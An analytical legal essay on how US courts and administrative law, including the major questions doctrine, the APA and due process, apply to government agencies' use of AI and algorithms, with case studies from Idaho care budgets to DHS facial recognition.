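A major questions challenge to giving every federal employee an AI assistant that summarizes documents and drafts letters would almost certainly fail. Agencies would rely on old, general statutes, which is usually a warning sign, but they have always used those statutes to equip their offices, so they would be claiming no new power. Agencies also have expertise in running their own offices. The total cost might reach billions of dollars, but Congress would have to appropriate the money.

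Suppose the FBI combined tax, travel, bank and location records on everyone in the country and continuously ran an AI system over them to identify possible crimes, much like the system O'Keefe imagines. The bureau would rely on its general statute on detecting crime.

The system would impose few compliance costs, so a challenger would have to stress its political significance. That shouldn't be difficult, because the system would put the whole population under investigation without suspicion, and Americans have argued about surveillance for decades. The power would also be new, because FBI agents have traditionally started with a tip or a suspect and have never claimed that this statute lets them examine everybody all the time.

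Congress has usually passed detailed laws when it allows intrusive methods, such as wiretaps and the matching of people's records between federal benefit programs. Roberts used the same kind of evidence against the tariffs, pointing out that Congress's other tariff laws were explicit and limited. The wording of the FBI statute is also awkward for the government, since it authorizes the attorney general to appoint officials to detect crime and mentions no other means of doing so.

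The government would have some good replies. Detecting crime is the FBI's job, so the agency has the relevant expertise. The statutory language is broad but not obscure. The Internal Revenue Service has compared tax returns with employers' reports by computer for decades, and the government would call the new system a larger version of the same thing.

I think the challenger would have the better argument, but a court might accept it without relying on the major questions doctrine. Kagan rejected the tariffs by reading the statute in context, and Lynch did much the same with section 215. Either approach could lead a court to conclude that a power to appoint detectives doesn't include a power to watch everyone.

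The major questions doctrine probably would not apply to most of the government's high-impact AI. A model that ranks tax returns for audit or helps decide disability claims can affect millions of people, but the agency already has power to examine every return or claim it receives. People harmed by those systems would do better to rely on the program's own statute or the Administrative Procedure Act. The doctrine could plausibly apply when an agency combines records from many sources to examine people it has no particular reason to suspect.

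Even then, a court would apply the doctrine only after somebody learned of the system and sued, whereas O'Keefe's ban would apply from the start. Congress could also satisfy the doctrine without requiring any testing or giving anyone a right to appeal.

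## What the Administrative Procedure Act requires when an agency deploys AI

Most people who want to challenge a federal agency's AI will have to use the APA, whether or not the system is important enough to raise a major question. They must first show that the agency has done something a court may review. Then they must show that it exceeded its authority, skipped a required procedure or gave poor reasons.

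Suppose a federal agency pays for home care under a statute that covers anyone who needs regular help with daily living. Caseworkers visit each applicant and judge whether they qualify. The agency then replaces the visits with a model that uses medical records and a questionnaire to score applicants from 0 to 100, and it orders its offices to refuse anyone who scores below 60. The statute hasn't changed, but the model gives less weight to living alone than the caseworkers did, so some people who used to qualify no longer do. One of them, a widower who can't bathe safely by himself, loses his care and sues. His case resembles the Arkansas Medicaid dispute, but that one involved a state agency, which the APA doesn't cover.

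### Getting into court

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The widower clearly has standing, but someone whom a model has only labeled may not. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses had standing to sue over the inaccurate flags. By the same reasoning, a person whom an agency's model wrongly rates as a fraud risk may lack standing until the agency acts on the rating or shares it.

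The APA generally allows challenges only to "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must determine someone's rights or duties or have some other legal consequence. Buying the model or testing it alongside the caseworkers wouldn't qualify, but the order to refuse anyone below 60 almost certainly would. The widower couldn't challenge the agency's use of AI in general, because *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990) requires plaintiffs to challenge particular actions. He also couldn't use the APA to challenge a presidential order urging agencies to adopt AI, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't an agency. If the home-care statute had its own procedure for judicial review, he would normally have to use that instead.

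Under the finality requirement, courts can't review most AI that only picks targets for investigation. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even a formal complaint from the Federal Trade Commission wasn't final, because it only required the company to defend itself. A model's suggestion that an investigator open a file is much further from a final decision.

The APA also excludes from judicial review matters that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a program that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest to put the resources into a nationwide effort. The Supreme Court refused to review the decision because Congress had given the service a lump sum and left it to decide how to spend it. The home-care agency could cite that case to defend spending less on caseworkers and more on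 software. It would have trouble defending the cutoff the same way, because "regular help with daily living" gives a judge a standard to apply. The Court reads this exclusion narrowly. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it reviewed the decision to add a citizenship question to the census even though Congress had left the census's form and content to the Secretary.

### When a model is a rule

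The APA's definition of a rule covers most agency statements that apply generally, have future effect and set policy. An order to refuse everyone who scores below 60 easily meets that definition. An agency must normally give notice and take public comment before making a rule, but the exemptions are broad and the agency would probably try to use several.

The agency might argue that the model is a matter of procedure, a new way of collecting and weighing the same evidence. In the closest precedent, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made body scanners a primary method of screening airport passengers without inviting public comment, and argued that this only changed how it carried out searches. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011) because the scanners, which produced images of passengers' bodies, affected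 the public so substantially. The court didn't doubt that TSA could use them. The widower's argument is stronger in one respect, because the model changes who gets care, whereas the scanners didn't change who was allowed to fly.

The agency might instead call the score a policy statement, which tells the public how officials expect to use their discretion and leaves them free to decide otherwise. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Pickus v. Board of Parole* (1974). The board had adopted a table that gave the usual time in prison for each combination of offense and prisoner score, and the court held that the table needed notice and comment because it was likely to influence decisions heavily. An agency that lets staff overrule a model is in a better position than the home-care agency, whose order doesn't allow it, but a court would want to know whether staff ever do.

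The agency also could not claim that it was only interpreting the statute. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), officials had told a dealer in lions and tigers that a rule requiring sound enclosures meant a fence eight feet high. Judge Richard Posner held that nobody could derive that number from the rule by interpretation. The agency could not derive a cutoff of 60 from the statute that way either.

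Two other exemptions depend on subject matter. One covers agency management and personnel, so an agency can tell its staff to draft letters with a chatbot without inviting public comment. The other covers public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, and it is the widower's biggest problem. Home care is a benefit, so the agency needn't invite comment unless another law or its own policy requires it.

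Congress has closed this gap for some programs, including veterans' benefits, and Medicare has its own comment requirement. Elsewhere the protection is shrinking. In 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew its 1971 promise to use notice and comment for benefits and grants. In an August 2026 final rule, summarized in ModernAction's *Rescinding Unnecessary Notice and Comment Procedures* (2026), another part of the government dropped its policy of inviting comment where the APA doesn't require it. As a result, airline passengers may have more right to comment on a scanner than disabled people have to comment on models used to decide their care.

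### Explaining a score

An agency that may skip notice and comment still needs good reasons for its decision. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency lost partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

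Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that language models tend to make the mistakes the Court warned against in *State Farm*. A model may invent a fact that contradicts the evidence, or lose track of a long record and overlook something important. Ascher and Lewis work for Governing for Impact, an advocacy group that has criticized the Trump administration's plans for AI.

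Courts have reviewed agencies' computer models for decades. An agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods and, if opponents challenge them, give a "full analytical defense." In 2007 the D.C. Circuit struck down parts of a rule that let truckers drive 11 hours a day, partly because the public had no chance to comment on the method behind the agency's crash-risk model. Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency using a language model to make rules must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers the results reliable.

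In the widower's case, the agency would have to show that the score measures the need for help and not something correlated with it, such as how often a person has seen a doctor. It would have to explain why it chose 60, why living alone now matters less, and what happens to people whose conditions were rare in the model's training data. People have arranged their lives around the care, and the Supreme Court expects an agency that changes course to consider such reliance. The agency should also explain why it rejected the obvious alternative of letting the model approve claims and leaving refusals to caseworkers.

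An agency must defend its decision with the reasons it relied on when it acted, a rule the Supreme Court laid down in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). It therefore can't wait for a lawsuit and then have a chatbot generate a justification for an AI system's score. It may also have trouble defending the decision if the vendor withholds the model's workings from officials as a trade secret.

Other lawyers expect the APA to restrict agencies' use of AI less. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, point out that nothing in the act bars agencies from using computational tools, even to recommend policy. If the final rule is well supported on its face, they think a court probably won't examine how the agency used AI, unless something suggests that officials relied on it too much. They advise agencies to ask a model for several options with their pros and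 cons and choose among them, which is safer than adopting a model's only proposal without further explanation.

Jones and Ünel's view is convincing when AI helps officials reach a conclusion they can defend without it. It fits the home-care case poorly, because the score is the agency's only reason for refusing the widower, and it can't defend the refusal without defending the score.

Courts review an agency's action on the record it had when it decided. In a rulemaking, the agency must also disclose the critical facts behind its proposal in time for comment. For the home-care model, that should include a description of the training data, a comparison with caseworkers' decisions, error rates for different groups of applicants, and the analysis behind the cutoff. It is less clear whether agencies must disclose more routine uses of AI. During a rulemaking on civil servants, Governing for Impact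 asked the Office of Personnel Management to disclose whether it had used AI and, if so, the prompts, the outputs and the checks staff performed. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher concedes that the APA may not require disclosure of every use, but thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned answer to comments that make the legal case for disclosure.

### What a court can order

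If the widower wins, he should get his case decided again under lawful rules. The APA doesn't provide damages for the months he went without care. Whether the ruling would help anyone else is now in dispute.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges can't issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). But the APA tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and courts have long taken this to mean that they can vacate a rule, which cancels it for everyone. Lubbers's *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?* notes that the Court expressly left open, in a footnote, whether the APA allows this.

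Lower courts have continued to cancel rules for everyone. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes one such decision, which relied on a 2025 First Circuit ruling. In October 2026, the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows courts to do this, in a case the Texas Medical Association brought. The Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) estimated a 76 percent chance that the Court would take the case.

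The answer would matter a lot for AI systems that make thousands of small decisions. The widower needs only his own care back, so if the Court limited relief to the plaintiffs, the agency could keep using the model for everyone else until they sued too. Most people who lose home care won't sue, though a class action might cover them. If courts can still vacate the order and one did so, the agency would have to go back to caseworkers for everyone, and it might no longer employ any.

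Judges can also leave an unlawful policy in place while the agency fixes it. The D.C. Circuit let the TSA keep using its scanners because removing them would have disrupted airport security. The agency didn't issue a final rule until 2016, almost five years later. An agency that has dismantled its old system would have a good argument for the same treatment.

### Writing and repealing rules with AI

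Agencies have also begun to use AI to review regulations. In July 2025, journalists reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team formerly led by Elon Musk, planned to review about 200,000 federal regulations with an AI tool and eliminate half of them. The tool reportedly made legal errors (Thubron, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*).

DOGE pitched one such tool, SweetREX, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, the tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each of the department's rules. Attorneys would review the suggestions and staff would make the final decision, but under the instructions, elimination was "the default case" and staff who disagreed were to write down their reasons. It's unclear whether HUD used the tool, and the department's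 AI inventory doesn't list it.

DOGE also estimated that SweetREX could cut the review of more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4 hours. But 36 hours is about 1.3 seconds per comment, so the starting figure isn't believable. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

The Transportation Department went further by planning to draft rules with Google's Gemini, ProPublica reported in January 2026. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, told colleagues that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the regulatory text. Staff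 would do the last 10 to 20 percent of the work, though the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

Other uses are less dramatic. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a proposal, and that the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments. The Treasury Department has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts documents. According to Coglianese in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic.

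Former officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with AI. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, said at a July 2026 panel that judges, who must trace the path from evidence to decision, will have difficulty if nobody knows what steps the system took. Using AI to review public comments is a particular risk because an agency must respond to significant comments, and the D.C. Circuit has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may violate that duty.

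In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher suggests that agencies run a model on comments from past rulemakings and compare the results with what staff found. Without such a test, staff may be able to check a summary of thousands of comments only by reading them all, which would cancel the time saved.

Repeals without comment are probably riskier still. The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", and in October 2025 a White House directive encouraged agencies to use this exception to repeal rules that are unlawful on their face. The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) calls this a novel use of the exception. Public comment can reveal that a rule is legal after all, even if it can't make an illegal rule legal, which is the directive's rationale for skipping it. If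 a model misreads the statute and the agency skips comment, the error may go unnoticed outside the agency until someone sues, and since *Loper Bright* the court won't defer to the agency's reading.

The administration answers that people remain in charge. DOGE's presentation told agencies that policy and legal teams must make all the decisions, and its former general counsel, James Burnham, has said agencies still need human experts to do substantial work after using AI. The Environmental Protection Agency says human supervision is still required throughout its processing of comments. If agencies actually work this way, most of their AI-assisted rules should survive this kind of challenge. But Ascher and Lewis note that DOGE's proposal allotted 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated repeal.

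Outsiders will rarely know whether an agency drafted a rule with AI, because agencies don't say and nobody can reliably tell from the text. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that this leaves potential challengers without the facts they need (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Courts presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Dooling thinks that presumption made sense when the public could assume that agencies wrote their own rules.

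### Which AI records agencies must keep

Evidence about how an agency used AI may also disappear. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system.

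| Probably a federal record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|
| A prompt that staff save in an agency system and share or use for official purposes | A prompt and answer from early research that nobody uses |
| An AI meeting summary that serves as the official account | AI notes that one employee keeps as a reminder |
| A model or code that the agency writes or commissions | An ordinary commercial product such as ChatGPT or Gemini |
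| A usage log that the agency captures for an investigation | A usage log that stays in the AI system and that nobody acts on |

Each agency decides which category applies. Even a record may not last long. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff use to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A saved prompt that produced a first draft of a rule would often qualify as intermediary. People generally have six years to sue under the APA, so the prompt could be gone long before anyone sues. The guidance doesn't cover the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

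The home-care model would be easier to trace. If the agency built it or paid a contractor to build it, the code and the copies of agency files used to train it are federal records. If the agency bought a commercial product and made few changes to it, the software isn't a record, but the documents about its purchase and operation probably are.

### Good reasons for a tool Congress never chose

AI also makes it easier for agencies to produce the paperwork that courts examine. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to write better-looking justifications without making better decisions. A judge who reads only the finished explanation could have trouble telling the difference, although test results and error rates are harder to embellish than prose.

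If the home-care agency had published the model's test results, answered the comments, explained the cutoff and given recipients time to adjust, the widower would probably lose his claims about the agency's procedure and reasons. That would be true even if no member of Congress had ever considered letting a model decide who gets care. The judge would have to look to the home-care statute, not the APA, to decide whether Congress had allowed the model. If Congress hadn't required a caseworker or a visit, the agency would probably win on that point too.

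## How courts have ruled on algorithmic decisions in the United States

Most agencies sued over algorithms were much less careful than that, and they have usually lost. Plaintiffs usually won because an agency had kept a formula secret, changed it without telling the public, or used it to accuse people without anyone checking the accusations. They seldom won by arguing that the legislature had never authorized the tool.

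The best-known cases are against state and local governments. Plaintiffs in these cases have mainly relied on the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment rather than the federal APA. The clause requires a state to give people notice and a fair chance to object before it takes away their liberty or property. Property here includes a benefit or a job that the law entitles someone to keep. Most of the systems in these cases were far simpler than today's language models, and some were little more than a scoring formula.

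### Care budgets in Idaho and care hours in Arkansas

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly Medicaid budget for help at home and in the community. The state's health department calculated each budget by applying a statistical formula to an assessment of the person's needs. In 2011 many budgets fell even though recipients' needs hadn't changed, and the department wouldn't disclose the formula because it considered the formula a trade secret. Several recipients sued with help from the ACLU of Idaho, and their case became a class action for about 4,000 people.

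In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill made the department hand over the formula. His first order protected people's budgets because the department's notices hadn't explained the cuts, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2015. In March 2016 he ruled against the formula itself. The department had built it from past spending records but had thrown out about two-thirds of them as incomplete or mistaken, and its own test had found worse results in some parts of the state. Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it took people's property arbitrarily, which violated due process. That ruling came almost five years after the cuts, though his earlier orders had kept many people from losing care.

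The court did not need to decide whether the Idaho legislature had approved the formula, because the department clearly had power to set budgets and a statute naming the formula wouldn't have made it constitutional. Winmill left the department free to build a better formula, which it agreed to do in a settlement.

The Arkansas plaintiffs, whose case is Calo and Citron's main example, won on procedure. The algorithm that replaced the nurses' judgment in January 2016 sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Some people gained hours, while others lost nearly half of theirs. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

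Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and other care recipients sued under Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favor. The department had published notice of its rule changes but didn't mention the algorithm, so the public had no chance to comment on the most important change. In a separate federal suit, a judge had found in 2016 that the department's letters to people who lost care didn't explain the cuts well enough.

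The temporary order helped only the people who had sued. A trial judge barred the algorithm for everyone in May 2018, about two years and four months after its use began, and then stopped the department from reviving it through an emergency rule.

An agency that loses a case on procedural grounds can often publish a proper notice and adopt the same algorithm again. But in Arkansas, legislators must review and approve most agency rules, so a proper rulemaking would have submitted the algorithm to them as well as to the public. None of the other state cases came as close to requiring legislative approval.

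### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher improved students' test results compared with what their earlier results predicted. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with its own software. The district wanted to push out most of the teachers rated ineffective on this score. The teachers' union and several teachers sued because they couldn't check whether the scores were right.

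The district admitted it didn't verify the scores. SAS wouldn't release its code, so an outside expert couldn't reproduce them. Each teacher's score depended on other teachers' results, so correcting one mistake could change many other scores. This gave the district a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He didn't order SAS to reveal its software, reasoning that if an agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, a court should strike down the agency's policy rather than force the company to disclose its secrets. The district then settled, agreeing not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

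The teachers lost another argument that bears more directly on authorization. They claimed that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational. Smith rejected this because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. If Texas law let the district evaluate and dismiss teachers, the district could choose a mediocre method, as long as teachers had a fair chance to contest the result. The district had used the scores in evaluations for about five years and dropped the software before Smith ruled, so no court had to order it to stop.

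Eric Loomis unsuccessfully challenged the use of a secret algorithm in his sentencing in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company wouldn't reveal how it weighed the answers.

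In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against a defendant who had challenged his sentence because the judge had considered scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. The court noted that he could check the answers that went into the program, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the scores. But it said that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that contain COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the program treats minority offenders fairly. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

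Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS well enough. Appellate judges with that limited understanding will find it hard to enforce a rule that the score can't determine a sentence, because a sentencing judge who relied on it heavily can always list other reasons. The appeal was about due process, and the justices didn't consider whether Wisconsin's legislature had approved such scores for sentencing.

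Houston's teachers and Loomis were both scored by secret formulas. The Houston district could end a teacher's career largely because of the score, but the Wisconsin court believed that Loomis's judge had weighed everything else too. An agency therefore has a much better chance in court if a human makes the decision and has independent reasons for it, which matches what Jones and Ünel say about the APA.

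### Computers that accused the innocent

Starting in October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud with no human involved. MiDAS compared what claimants and their former employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over several months, which made it look as though the worker had earned money in weeks when they were out of work. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system usually recorded fraud.

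The state charged a penalty of four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and took money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that roughly 93 percent were wrong. Including cases with some human involvement, the system accused around 40,000 people of fraud. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, after 22 months. In early 2017 it settled a separate federal suit by agreeing not to let computers alone decide whether someone had committed fraud.

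In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit refused at an early stage to dismiss a due process claim against several agency officials. Government officials are usually immune from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The judges thought it was already clear, even though the software was new, that a state must give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their benefits and refunds.

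The other case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 in state court. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The claimants who received money had waited most of a decade. Plaintiffs suing a federal agency under the APA, by contrast, can't win damages.

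In a more recent case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and denied the detective immunity for now.

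The department's policy treated a match only as a lead, and Osorio claims that the detective didn't properly check it. The ruling fits the Michigan cases, because in both places officials seem to have skipped the investigation that should have followed when a computer flagged someone. Neither the ruling nor the Michigan cases would stop police from using facial recognition to produce leads.

### Immigration detention and humanities grants

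Federal agencies have lost for similar reasons. When ICE arrests someone for an immigration violation, an officer normally decides whether to detain the person or release them until their hearing. Since about 2013, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has made a recommendation based on the person's danger to the public and risk of flight. In 2017 ICE removed the program's ability to recommend release, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

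The New York Civil Liberties Union sued the government for the program's data. From 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of the people it had rated low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 percent. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), almost three years after the release rate fell, Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that immigration law and ICE's own regulations probably required an individual decision for each person, and that the New York office had replaced those decisions with a blanket policy of refusing release. He ordered ICE to stop detaining people under that policy.

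This case comes closer to the question of authorization than the state cases do. Congress had given officers the power to choose between detention and release, and ICE had set up its software so that it no longer recommended release. But Hellerstein objected to the loss of that choice, not to the use of software. ICE could have kept using a risk score that sometimes recommended release without a new statute.

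The government's use of ChatGPT led to a similar dispute in 2025. DOGE helped cancel more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. A DOGE employee pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labor during the Holocaust.

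Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. In 2026, about a year after the cancellations, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints it disliked, and had also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the endowment's grants.

That last holding is about who made the decision. The endowment's chairman has statutory power over its grants, so if he had read ChatGPT's answers and canceled the same grants himself, the objection to DOGE's authority would have disappeared. The cancellations would still have violated the First Amendment, because the government is responsible for viewpoint discrimination even when it uses a chatbot to sort the grants.

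### A data program that Congress never authorized

The clearest federal ruling about authority came on October 9, 2026. The Justice Department had demanded complete voter lists, including Social Security and driver's license numbers, from 49 states and Washington, D.C. At least 18 states complied. The department sent their lists to DHS, which checked the voters against SAVE, a federal database of immigration and citizenship records. The participating states agreed to remove, within 45 days, voters whom the Justice Department flagged as ineligible.

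Common Cause, an advocacy group, and individual voters sued over the Justice Department's program for checking voters' immigration status. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the whole program (Rivas, 2026, *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*). The department had relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1960 and two later voter registration statutes, and she found that none of them authorized the program. According to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*, she thought these laws were meant to protect the right to vote, not to take it away.

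Sooknanan also found that the department hadn't properly considered how often its data would be wrong. Many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and federal records may still list them as noncitizens years later. She found that the program had already removed citizens from voter rolls. The department had argued that everyone on a state's voter list could count as the "subject" of a fraud investigation under its privacy rules, an argument she called "nonsensical".

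Checking names against a database doesn't require AI, but Sooknanan's reasoning on authority, as Rivas describes it, would also apply if a language model had compared the records. She asked whether any statute let the department gather this information from states and use it to press them to remove voters. Judge Lynch asked a similar question about phone records in *ACLU v. Clapper*, which also concerned newly collected data, not files the government already held.

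The Justice Department had already sued individual states for their voter lists, and Rich Miller (2026), in *Illinois becomes 19th state to beat back DOJ on voter database seizure*, reports that by July 31 the department had lost all 19 cases that district judges had decided. In the Illinois case, Judge Colleen Lawless held that the 1960 act covers records that come into an election official's possession, whereas Illinois had created its voter database itself. She also noted that the act forbids officials to alter the records it covers, while later statutes require states to keep their lists up to date. Even when a statute lets the government demand records, a judge may look closely at which records it covers.

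Sooknanan vacated the policy, so the department can no longer use the lists that at least 18 states voluntarily gave it. If the Supreme Court decides that the APA doesn't let judges cancel a policy for everyone, a ruling like this might protect only the people who sued. States can still check their own rolls with SAVE. The Supreme Court has allowed the use of a database to review voter rolls, according to a video report accompanying CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, so such checks will probably continue in some form.

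### Facial recognition on the street

Illinois and Chicago have made the most direct argument that a federal agency needed Congress's permission for an AI tool. In January 2026 they sued the Department of Homeland Security over Operation Midway Blitz, a deportation campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. Most of the suit, which makes at least 17 claims, is about arrests, tear gas and other tactics, but two claims concern Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans people's faces and fingerprints and compares them with government databases.

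According to State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), DHS launched the app around June 2025 and had used it in the field more than 100,000 times by the time of the suit. Agents may scan anyone they encounter, and the person can't refuse. DHS keeps the scans for 15 years, even those of US citizens. In one incident, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez on his way home from the gym. He told them he was a citizen but had no identification, and they believed him only after scanning his face. In another, agents stopped a 16-year-old citizen on his bicycle near a high school and apparently photographed his face.

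Illinois and Chicago, the plaintiffs, begin their argument about authority with Congress's statutes on biometric data. Congress told DHS to collect this data from visa applicants and from people entering or leaving the country. Inside the country, Congress provided for fingerprinting and photographing immigrants once the government has started proceedings to remove them. The plaintiffs argue that these specific grants leave no power to scan anyone else, such as a teenager on a bicycle.

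DHS could reply that Congress only required it to take fingerprints in those situations and didn't forbid it to do so elsewhere. Immigration officers also have statutory power to question anyone they believe to be an alien, and the app could help them identify people more quickly. This argument seems reasonable when an officer already suspects that someone is an alien. It is much weaker when the officer has no reason to think so, and DHS acknowledged in its privacy analysis that agents might scan citizens. The power to question someone also doesn't obviously include the power to keep a photo of their face for 15 years.

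Illinois and Chicago also claim that DHS acted arbitrarily. The government's facial recognition program at airports and border crossings had let citizens decline to be photographed and had kept their photographs only until it verified their identity. A 2023 DHS directive required testing for bias and barred agents from using facial recognition as the only basis for an enforcement action. DHS rescinded the directive by February 2025. Illinois and Chicago argue that it never adequately explained these changes.

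No judge has ruled on either claim. The government asked the court to dismiss the suit in March 2026, and Judge Sara Ellis heard argument on September 2, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. She dismissed the case on November 30, according to a Chicago Sun-Times article quoted in *Isabel's afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026). Ellis found that Illinois and Chicago lacked standing because they had sued four months after the campaign began, when many of the agents had already left, so any future harm was "speculation".

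Ellis wrote that she didn't condone the government's conduct, and she gave the plaintiffs until February 1, 2027, to try again. She advised them to focus on policies that directly affect them and that agents are enforcing at the time of filing.

A person agents have scanned might be a better plaintiff than a state. DHS will presumably hold Gutierrez's photograph until 2040, so he has a continuing complaint even if no agent stops him again. *Clapper* would help him show an injury. The government would cite *TransUnion* in response, though the inaccurate files in that case belonged to a private company, not the police.

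### Grounds, results and delays

| Ground | Case | People affected | Result | How long the practice ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due process | *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho care budgets) | About 4,000 | Plaintiffs won | Almost 5 years, with earlier orders protecting budgets |
| Due process | *Houston Federation of Teachers* (teacher scores) | Teachers with test-based scores | Claim survived, then a settlement | About 5 years, until the district dropped it |
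| Due process | *Cahoo* and *Bauserman* (Michigan fraud findings) | Around 40,000 accused | Claims survived; $20 million settlement in *Bauserman* | 22 months, until the agency stopped |
| Due process | *State v. Loomis* (sentencing scores) | One defendant in the case | State won; court added warnings | Not stopped |
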